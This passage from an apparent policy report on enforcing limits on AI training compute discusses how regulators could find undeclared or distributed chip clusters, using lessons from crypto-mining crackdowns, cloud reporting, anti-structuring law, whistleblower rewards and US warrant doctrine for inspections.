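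These evaluators assess models and safety practices rather than account for chips. Many of the chips are also in cloud companies' data centers, far from the laboratory's offices. A regulator could copy some of the working arrangements, such as company computers and a secure room on site, but it couldn't let the inspected company choose the witnesses or withhold evidence. Redactions should apply to the published inspection report, after the regulator has seen everything.

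Staffing is another concern. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This is a strong objection to using so few people to judge whether a company's models are safe, but counting chips is a much narrower task. At five minutes a chip, six inspectors could make the 230 checks for a 10,000-chip site in little more than three hours, although reviewing the job logs would take longer.

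## Finding large undeclared facilities

Inspectors can only visit addresses they know about, and someone planning a prohibited run may not register the chips. Sales records should expose many such owners, but Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no records to follow. The regulator then has to look for the building. A working cluster uses electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, but the power use and the heat are both harder to notice at a smaller site.

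### How each signal fades with size

An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then usually 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses, which brings the total to between 1.7 and 2 kilowatts per chip. The table applies that range to sites of five sizes. For comparison, an average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts. The last two columns give Scher and colleagues' ratings of the evidence available to a government searching its own territory.

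| H100s | Power for the whole site | Uses about as much as | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170–200 MW | 150,000 homes | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| 10,000 | 17–20 MW | 15,000 homes | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1,000 | 1.7–2 MW | A large hospital | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| 100 | 170–200 kW | A supermarket | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
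| 16 | 30 kW | A restaurant | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |

On these ratings, power monitoring stops being useful somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, and satellite images stop being useful between 1,000 and 100. Newer chips are harder to find because they need less power for the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, draws about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 40% less than real H100s would.

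A site with 100,000 H100s needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, which the owner has to arrange with the utility well in advance. Burying the lines would take a long time, and Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would be visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100s can often use the ordinary local network, and one with 16 may need no new connection.

Electricity bills can help inspectors find medium-sized sites. Computers may run all night, while an office or a school uses much less power after closing time, so a rented office that draws 200 kilowatts at 3 a.m. is worth checking. Bakeries and cold stores also run at night, so high night-time use alone doesn't show that a site is a data center.

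An owner could avoid drawing power from a utility by generating electricity on site. Large gas turbines need a pipeline and, in the United States, an air quality permit that often lists their number and capacity. Diesel is easier to arrange for a small site. A 30-kilowatt generator fits on a trailer, but one supplying 2 megawatts burns about 13,000 liters a day, so a tanker truck would have to deliver fuel every two or three days.

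Heat is also harder to detect at smaller sites. The largest sites have rows of outdoor cooling units and show up clearly in thermal images. A 30-kilowatt site produces as much heat as twenty household electric heaters, and ordinary air conditioning can remove it.

Construction permits and deliveries reveal the most when someone builds a new facility. The servers for 100,000 H100s weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, and the transformers and chillers come from specialized suppliers that a regulator can question. The servers for 1,000 H100s would fit on one large truck and in a room smaller than a tennis court. If that room is in an existing warehouse, the only public trace may be a permit for electrical work.

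MIRI's staff reach a similar conclusion. In the notes to the earlier draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. They therefore leave the smaller sites to domestic police and regulators. They also point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because such tests were so hard to detect.

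Scher and colleagues set deadlines by cluster size. Authorities would have one day to find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100 and two years for the rest. Each deadline falls just before the smallest clusters it covers could finish a 10^24 FLOP run, so larger clusters could finish before they had to be found. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would need little more than two days and could finish a week before the ten-day deadline.

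### How Epoch AI measures data centers from outside

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a public database of 13 large American sites. A year later, the database covered 99 sites worldwide, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

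Most searches start with a lead from the news, a company announcement or a commercial database. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They look for three things together, because a warehouse or factory may have any one of them:

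- cooling units with fans, around the building or on its roof;
- a row of backup generators, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks;
- a substation nearby.

They then estimate the power of the computing equipment from the cooling:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. After allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies, they estimate the number of chips by dividing the electrical power left for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the chip model, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

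Epoch AI reports that 80% of its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has also made larger mistakes. After mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another, it first put one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious outdoor fans.

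That margin of error matters most at sites the regulator already knows about. If a company declares 100 megawatts and secretly uses 120, the extra 20 megawatts are well within the margin but can power 10,000 H100s. A company that wanted to cheat might therefore add a hall to a registered campus rather than put up a separate building in a remote area, and meters and inspectors would have to detect it.

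The 46% coverage does not reliably indicate how many hidden sites a government would find. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is at sites it has not tried to cover. A government could also read utility records and unpublished permits. But few of the owners were trying to hide their sites, and many had announced them. Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which could include a site with 50,000 H100s.

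The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. A regulator would have to train its own analysts or hire people who already do this work.

### China's miners after the ban

Cryptocurrency miners offer a better test because many of them hide. China mined about two-thirds of the world's bitcoin in 2020, using about 86 terawatt-hours of electricity, according to the research firm Rystad Energy, cited in Fortune (2021). That is an average of nearly 10 gigawatts.

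China's government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked the effect using data from mining pools, services that let miners combine their work and share the rewards. China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August, jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022. Mining at that level would have taken roughly 2 gigawatts with typical machines of the time, more than Colossus 2 draws today.

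The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have rebuilt so much in a month. They think many miners had never stopped and had routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe enough to use Chinese relays. Such rerouting makes every national figure uncertain. Germany, for example, appeared to have 3% of the world's mining, although the researchers knew of no significant mines there. They report that the hidden Chinese miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

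Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite a 2021 ban. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) cites Hashrate Index data showing that China had 14% of the world total in October 2025, and credits cheap power and a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces. This is discouraging for a training ban, since few governments have more power over their utilities. But nobody outside China knows how hard local officials looked for the mines, and some may have welcomed a customer for surplus electricity, so the ban's failure doesn't show that the mines were impossible to find.

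### Malaysia's hunt for stolen electricity

Malaysia has been searching for cryptocurrency miners, mostly those who steal electricity, because mining is legal there if the operator pays for the power and has any required license. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, first found miners stealing its power in 2018, when it recorded 610 cases, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports that between 2020 and late 2025 the utility found power theft at 14,489 premises and lost 5.14 billion ringgit (about $1.2 billion), mostly to miners. The police opened only 77 investigation files as a result.

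*Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* (Weeks, Chan and Ismail) describes how drones scan shops and abandoned houses for unexpected heat, while police on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. The miners also install heat shields and move from one empty building to another. One mine opened in a half-finished shopping mall in early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it went viral.

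Police can find sites too small for satellites to help. Working with utility staff, police in Johor found three houses and a shop-house where people were mining Bitcoin. They raided the four sites in July 2026 and seized 71 machines that had been running for about a month, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). If each machine drew a typical 3 kilowatts, the average site used about 50 kilowatts, as much as 40 H100s in their servers.

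Finding the Johor sites within a month was probably unusually fast. They cost the utility about 17,000 ringgit each in that month, while the national losses average 355,000 ringgit per site. If the average mine stole electricity at the same rate as the Johor sites, it ran for about 21 months before anyone found it. Johor's other raids suggest a shorter time. From January 2025 to June 2026, police there seized 158 machines that had used nearly a million ringgit of stolen electricity, or between six and seven months' worth per machine. A few very large mines could account for much of the difference. Forty H100s would need about nine and a half months for a prohibited run, so the regulator would find them in time at Johor's pace but not at the national one.

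Household meters caught surprisingly little. Malaysia had installed 5.56 million smart meters by 2025, according to Malay Mail (2026), and The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) puts the losses they exposed at 41 million ringgit, less than 1% of the total above. The likely reason is that many miners connect to the line before it reaches the meter. The utility has therefore begun to fit meters to the transformers that supply whole neighborhoods:

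unexplained power = transformer reading − customers' meter readings − normal line losses

This is the inventory difference again, applied to electricity instead of uranium. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that the utility also keeps a database of suspect premises and their owners or tenants. Such a database is worth copying because it may help connect a new site with people who have moved from an old one.

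The government did not form a special committee to coordinate the agencies until November 2025, seven years after the first cases. Between 2022 and May 2026, the authorities seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people, but police in the state of Perak were still finding mines that November.

### Why AI chips may be easier or harder to find

Cryptocurrency miners lose little by spreading their machines across many sites, because each machine works independently. Ten machines in each of a hundred houses earn as much as a thousand in one hall. An AI developer who scatters chips this way has to train over slow connections, which wastes computing power. AI chips are also far more expensive than mining machines and need more specialized technicians, so fewer people can assemble a cluster, and those who can are more likely to be known to the industry.

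But the Malaysian miners were caught because they stole electricity, and an AI developer has little reason to do that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's power for 16 H100s costs about $26,000, roughly 5% of the price of the chips. A developer who can afford the chips can pay the bill, and the transformer meter will then show no sign of theft. The regulator would have to notice a paying customer that uses more power than its stated business should need.

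Miners also have to stay in contact with a mining pool, which is the only reason the Cambridge researchers could estimate how much mining continued in China. A training run at one site needs no outside contact. And a mine has to run for months to earn back its cost, while a developer can switch everything off as soon as the model is finished.

### False alarms

Most buildings that use a lot of power do not contain undeclared clusters. Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings that draw more than a megawatt, and five of them do. A screening program that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 300 false alarms. Sending inspectors to every flagged site would take months, so the regulator should first try to rule sites out remotely.

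Factories are often easy to check because inspectors can compare their output with their power use. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has converted it into a data center. Shipping records could show which to visit first. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a plant that draws 100 megawatts should produce around 170 tonnes a day. If it ships only 140 and its stocks aren't growing, it is using about 18 megawatts for something else, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Similar arithmetic works for a desalination plant.

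Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out, since they also need cooling and constant power and ship no products. An operator could show that its mining pool pays it in proportion to the electricity it uses. Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out, because a building full of web servers can have the same generators, chillers and substation as one full of AI chips. Customers' bills may not list the hardware they rent, so an inspector may have to go inside to check.

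## Catching training spread across many small sites

Satellite images and power meters work best on large buildings, so someone planning a prohibited run might divide the chips among many sites, each too small to need registering. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but newer training methods need far less communication. So the regulator also has to look for the people, purchases and rented computing that link the sites.

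### Why the sites can be far apart

Developers usually speed up training by giving each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and different data. After every step, the groups average their changes to the weights so that the copies stay identical. A large model has billions of weights, so these exchanges normally need the very fast links inside a data center.

With low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the largest changes in compressed form. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some computing, but the sites can use ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. It distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized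 training, in which many contributors pool their chips and nobody is in charge. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several of their own data centers, but those sites are large enough to register.

The largest published run over the internet is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed what they sent by a factor of more than 146. Rahman puts the run at about 4.8×10^23 FLOP and notes that it spent 94.5% of its time computing, so the slow connections cost little. It compares with the legal limits as follows:

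| Rule | Training limit | Covenant-72B relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10^22 FLOP | 48 times as large |
| MIRI draft: prohibition | 10^24 FLOP | 48% |
| EU AI Act: extra safety duties | 10^25 FLOP | 5% |
| California's SB 53: transparency duties | 10^26 FLOP | 0.5% |

The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it is far behind the frontier. Lidin and colleagues also expected each participant to use a server powerful enough to need registering under MIRI's draft. The run is therefore good evidence that training works over the internet, but not that it works at sites below the 16-chip threshold.

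Rahman's modeling from May 2026 finds that sites below every proposed registration threshold could together exceed all these limits, though at a higher cost than a single cluster. But the modeling extrapolates far beyond anything tested. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion parameters, while the simulations use up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

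### Which countermeasures are worth their cost

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if a government introduced them, and by the burden on everyone who is not breaking the law:

| Countermeasure | Recommended | Burden on others | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register that also verifies locations | Yes | Low | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Very low | High | Low |
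| Memory threshold for registration | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | No | Extreme | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | No | Medium | Very low | Very low |

A chip register helps detect distributed training because such training wastes computing and needs more chips in total than one cluster would. If the register covers nearly all of a country's chips, few are left for secret sites, however small those sites are. Location checks can't cover many of the chips already sold, and Rahman expects that gap to last as long as those chips remain useful. The rating is probably lower against states because they are better able to smuggle chips or make their own.

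Whistleblower programs need no new hardware and place almost no burden on honest companies. A government can protect and pay people on its own territory but has little to offer an engineer inside another country's secret program, so these programs rate low against states. The memory threshold gets a middling rating because it makes evasion more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Bandwidth caps would have to apply to almost everyone, because there are too many broadband customers to audit and the average American household connection is already fast enough for this kind of training. An effective cap would have to be far below current speeds. The "high" rating in the table is based on the assumption that a government could enforce such a cap. Elsewhere, Rahman says caps would likely fail because a determined developer could get around them.

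Traffic monitoring is less burdensome but also much less useful. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider sees only how much data a site exchanges and with whom, and a small training site can operate without exchanging more data than a household does. Barnett lists help from internet providers as a possible response but concedes that competent adversaries might defeat it. Rahman's verdict seems right for screening a whole country, but once investigators have found one suspicious site, a court order for its connection records could help them find others.

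The ratings against private groups matter most for a national ban, because the regulator mainly has to deal with companies and individuals under its own law. The ratings against states matter when a government wants to know whether a rival is cheating.

### Counting chips together and punishing splits

If the law counts chips one building at a time, owners have an incentive to spread them across several buildings. Banking law addresses a similar problem by requiring banks to add together a customer's cash transactions from the same day when applying the $10,000 reporting threshold. A chip law could likewise add up all the chips under common control, wherever they are.

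"Control" should include the power to decide what the chips compute. Otherwise a developer could lend money to 40 small firms, have each buy 12 chips, and truthfully say it owned none of them. But a landlord or a finance company with no say over the computing shouldn't have to register as if it ran one large cluster.

Counting chips together works only if investigators can tell who controls them. Congress could therefore also make it an offense to divide chips, or help someone divide them, to avoid registration. It could base this on the federal offense of "structuring", which means breaking up cash transactions to avoid the bank's report and applies even if the money is legal. Similarly, a prosecutor in a chip case would have to prove the purpose of the split, but not that the chips had trained a prohibited model. Evidence of that purpose might include messages, a shared source of money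 or a series of purchases just below the threshold.

The banking offense has caused two problems that a chip law should avoid. The first was over what prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1994 because the jury had not been told to decide whether he knew that structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge. A chip statute should require proof that the defendant knew about the registration duty and meant to avoid it, but not that the defendant knew splitting was itself a crime.

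The other problem was overreach by the Internal Revenue Service, which seized bank accounts from small businesses because of their pattern of deposits. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the money in the cases it sampled had been obtained legally, and Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A laboratory that buys only 16 H100s to avoid the paperwork, or sells its seventeenth, has obeyed the law. A suspicious pattern should therefore justify questions and perhaps a temporary seal on the chips, with a quick hearing before a judge, but not permanent confiscation.

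### Rented chips and records that providers share

A developer can also split a run without owning any chips, by renting from several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND calculation in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could be divided into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. A provider that identifies its customers still doesn't know what they rent elsewhere. If providers report customers who use more than 27,800 H100-hours a month, a tenth of what a prohibited run needs, a customer could rent 25,000 hours a month from each of three providers and none of them would report it. At that rate, the customer could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in less than four months.

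Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch training spread across many small sites by pooling records they mostly have already. They consider jobs that run one after another or in parallel, and training disguised as other work. Each provider would record the hardware, running time and network use of large jobs, classify the work and report it under a coded customer identifier. A central body could then connect related jobs at different providers without collecting customers' data or code.

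Their case depends on several assumptions:

- fewer than ten providers can host frontier training;
- all of them identify their customers;
- they share reports with each other or with a regulator;
- a developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The first is reasonable for the largest models but not for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a provider with a thousand chips could help someone exceed it. The last is doubtful under a ban. Seferis and Fist would count detection as a success if it forced an offender to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved ahead by then. A ban is meant to stop that progress, so a three-year run could still produce a dangerous model. Their method also covers only rented chips, so the register would have to cover companies that own their hardware.

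Kryś and colleagues agree that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and complain that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow. American banks are already allowed to share information about suspected money laundering, and a 2001 law protects them from being sued for it. Cloud providers would need similar protection. Sending records to the regulator would be safer than sending them to each other, because providers compete for customers and could use a rival's customer list to set prices or poach business.

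The reporting threshold would also have to be lower than for a single provider, or the regulator would never receive the small amounts it needs to add up. This would intrude more on customers' privacy. As one compromise, providers could submit smaller customers' totals under codes, with names released only when the combined total passes the higher threshold.

### Following the purchases

Even a scattered operation has to buy its chips, servers and network equipment. Rahman argues that private buyers in a market economy could hardly hide purchases on the scale needed for a frontier model, and suggests auditing organizations suspected of undisclosed spending on computing. Sellers' reports would help investigators spot suspicious groups of buyers. For example, thirty new companies that each buy 14 chips in one quarter may be unrelated startups, but inspectors should visit them if they share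 a bank account and an electrician.

This is more convincing for an operation that costs hundreds of millions of dollars than for one that costs a few million, an ordinary equipment budget for many honest firms. Tracing can also be slow. The investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed says it follows the law. If investigators need two years for one large, well-known buyer, they will need a much faster procedure to stop a training run before it finishes.

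### How the number of sites affects the risk of discovery

Every extra site gives a neighbor, landlord or electrician another chance to notice something. If each site has a chance p of discovery in a year and discoveries are independent, the chance that the authorities find at least one of n sites is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site has a 1% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of discovering at least one is about 63% for 100 sites and 99% for 500. Rules that force an evader to use more sites therefore help even if they don't prevent the training. Rahman estimates that the memory threshold forces an evader to use about five times as many sites. An operation that would otherwise need 20 sites would then need 100, which raises its chance of discovery from 18% to 63%.

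But discoveries probably aren't independent, because the same people choose the buildings, hire the technicians and decide how careful to be. Suppose half of all operations are careful and have a 0.1% chance of discovery per site, while the other half are careless and have a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the results are less encouraging:

| Sites | Chance of at least one discovery, if independent | Chance with careful and careless operations |
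|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
| 500 | 99% | 70% |

The average also obscures the most worrying cases, such as a careful operation with 500 sites, which would have only a 39% chance of being discovered in a year. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure for hidden AI chips.

The number of sites a developer needs also depends on the limit it wants to exceed. In a blog post from April 2026, MIRI argued that an illicit network would need tens of thousands of sites and could never keep them all secret. Rahman's later paper refers to hundreds or thousands of sites for a frontier-scale model, and a run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer. If there were only five sites, and each had a 1% chance of being found in a year, the authorities would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them that year. To catch a small operation, they would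 have to depend on the chip register and on people who know about the operation.

### Challenge inspections

Discovering one site is useful only if investigators recognize what it is and can find the rest. A room with a dozen chips may be legal. If officials suspect that it belongs to a larger training operation, they can make a challenge inspection. They would look at who pays the rent and the power bill, who maintains the machines, what software is running and which other computers it contacts. Because a training site has to send its updates to other computers, inspectors may be able to trace the whole network from a single machine.

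Some training methods allow a run to continue after losing a few sites. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. Inspecting them one at a time would also warn the remaining operators. Training continues while the regulator tries to identify every site, so the regulator should probably act once it can reach enough sites to stop the run.

As a precedent, Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the yearly limit for each country under the New START treaty, and the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. More importantly, the inspectors went to declared bases, so the treaty doesn't show that short-notice visits find hidden sites, though it does show that rivals can accept them.

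### Rewards for people who report

A distributed operation needs people to install and repair equipment in many places, and any of them could report it. The closest American proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* sets out the main terms:

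- A person whose original information leads to a fine can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.
- The bureau must open a formal investigation within 60 days of a report it finds credible, and update the whistleblower every 30 days.
- Fines for export violations pay for the rewards and the program's running costs.
- The bill promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

The bureau would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Federal employees could not claim rewards for information they found through their work.

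The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and sent it to the House. *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (wtfvote.us) lists the last action there as "Held at the desk". The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks, 2026) named three chip measures as likely additions to the Senate's defense bill, and this bill was not among them. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

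Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. It would need different terms, because 60 days is far too long when a thousand H100s can finish a prohibited run in twelve days. A share of the fine could also be worthless if the offender is a shell company with no money. Rewards could instead come from selling the seized chips to a registered owner. At Rahman's price of $25,000 each, 100 H100s would bring in $2.5 million, and a reward of 10% to 30% would be $250,000 to $750,000. That is a strong incentive for a technician, but perhaps not for a researcher who expects to make millions from the model.

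People who report undeclared sites also need protection from losing their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still pending in November 2026, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An electrician who works for a building's owner might not be covered. A training ban should protect anyone who reports an undeclared site, whoever employs them.

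### Would enforcement require control of all computing?

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications running on a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, so governing it as one thing would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Rethinking AI Governance*, a related conference abstract, lists data, chips, the internet, cloud providers and software among the things regulators would have to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Mueller's position the strongest skeptical one in the literature, and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

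Kryś and colleagues add a more specific worry. If a run has no central operator, officials may have nobody to order to stop. They cite Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, as a sign of how much hardware the public might contribute. (They also caution that AI training is a very different kind of work.)

Covenant-72B suggests that this problem is still manageable. Anyone could join the run, but participants exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator program chose which updates to use in each round. A court order to Cloudflare could at least have interrupted the training. All participants could also see the storage locations, so an investigator could have found them by joining. A secret network could avoid open recruitment, but it would lose the volunteers who make this approach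 powerful.

Kryś and colleagues themselves expect large stocks of chips to remain a major advantage, because low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but not how much they need. As long as dangerous training needs many specialized chips, a government can enforce a ban on training above a fixed size by tracking those chips, without controlling every computer. Mueller's argument is strong against the much broader goal of regulating everything people call AI.

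How long that remains true depends on algorithms and on how widely the chips spread. Barnett suggests that if a memory threshold proved insufficient, governments could lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or assign intelligence agencies to look for hidden networks. Lowering that limit would bring more laboratories and small firms under supervision, and eventually people with a few powerful graphics cards at home, at which point Mueller's objection would be much harder to answer.

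## When US inspectors may enter without a warrant

A tip or a failed location check can lead a regulator to a suspicious building, but inspectors need a legal right to enter it. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. An inspection to check compliance with regulations, rather than to investigate a crime, is called an administrative search. It normally requires the owner's consent or a warrant, although judges issue these warrants more readily than warrants for police searches. In a few "closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing, inspectors don't need a warrant. No court has decided whether AI data centers could become a closely regulated industry.

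### From apartments to junkyards

The Supreme Court developed these rules in a series of cases that Hartz (2024) reviews in *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeals court opinion. In the first, *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), Roland Camara refused to let a San Francisco housing inspector into his apartment without a warrant, and the Court agreed with him. It reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant can't tell whether the law allows the inspection or where the inspector's power ends.

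But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The city only had to follow reasonable standards for inspecting an area, based for example on the type of building or the time since the last visit, and didn't need evidence that Camara's apartment broke the housing code. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse.

The first exception came in *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), after federal agents broke the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom. Officials had inspected liquor businesses without warrants since before the Fourth Amendment, so the Court accepted that Congress could authorize such inspections. But it held that the agents could not force their way in, because the statute only let the government fine an owner who refused entry. A developer close to finishing a prohibited model might choose to pay a fine,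 so a chip law should state whether inspectors may force a door.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), agents found two sawed-off rifles in a licensed gun dealer's storeroom. Federal gun regulation was comparatively recent, but the Court thought frequent, unannounced inspections were essential because a dealer could quickly hide a violation. It also noted that inspections help keep guns in regular channels and traceable, which is also the purpose of a chip register.

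The government then tried to extend the exception to almost every workplace. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a safety inspector wanted to inspect an electrical and plumbing business without a warrant, though he had received no complaint about it. The government argued that employers would hide hazards while inspectors got a warrant. The Court answered that inspectors could get one without telling the business (*ex parte*) and then arrive unannounced, and it expected most owners to consent without a warrant anyway. It also objected that the law let officers in the field choose when and whom to search.

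In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of mines. The statute required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, and if an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order. A quarry owner objected that federal regulation of quarries had begun only in 1966. The Court replied that a long history of regulation was not essential, because requiring one would rule out warrantless inspections in new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power.

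*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these decisions into a test. Police had visited a junkyard whose owner had no license and no record of his stock, copied the identification numbers of the vehicles, and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the visit. An industry must first be closely regulated, and a warrantless inspection must then meet three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
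2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The rules are certain and regular enough to replace a warrant, which means that they tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

### Hotels and the chance to object first

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court narrowed the exception. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court struck it down because it gave hotels no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers a challenge to the demand before the hotel faces penalties for refusing. Police who feared that a hotel would falsify its register could guard the register until a hearing or get an *ex parte* warrant.

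Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court disagreed, because hotels mostly faced ordinary rules, such as those on licenses, taxes and hygiene, and running one was not inherently dangerous. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hartz also infers from the opinion that the existence of an inspection rule can't prove that an industry is closely regulated, because then every such rule would justify itself.

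### Dog kennels, lobster boats and hired cars

Lower courts have since read *Burger* and *Patel* in different ways. In *Johnson v. Smith*, Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas, challenged a state law that allowed inspections without notice or a warrant and required him to pay $200 if nobody let the inspector in within 30 minutes. A district court dismissed his challenge. In June 2024, the appeals court revived the Fourth Amendment claim and sent it back for more evidence, but did not strike down the law.

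To decide whether training kennels were closely regulated, Hartz considered four factors:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive its regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it in the same way;
- the danger to the public if nobody regulated it.

Most of these factors weighed against allowing warrantless inspections of kennels. Only nine states allowed similar inspections, whereas the Court in *Burger* pointed to 38 state laws on junkyards. Hartz also took a strict view of necessity, requiring the state to show from experience that its rules would fail if inspectors used *ex parte* warrants, which it had not done. Johnson had argued that a mistreated dog doesn't recover in the time it takes to get a warrant. Data center operators could not make that argument, because a chip carries no trace of the work it was doing an hour earlier.

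*Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), from the federal appeals court in Boston, was more favorable to the government. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that records the boat's position once a minute whenever the boat is in the water, even at the dock or on a private trip. The court upheld this as a lawful warrantless search. Maine had to show that it needed to search without warrants, but it did not have to prove that tracking every boat once a minute was the least intrusive method. Officials also had no discretion, because the trackers followed every covered boat and collected only time and position.

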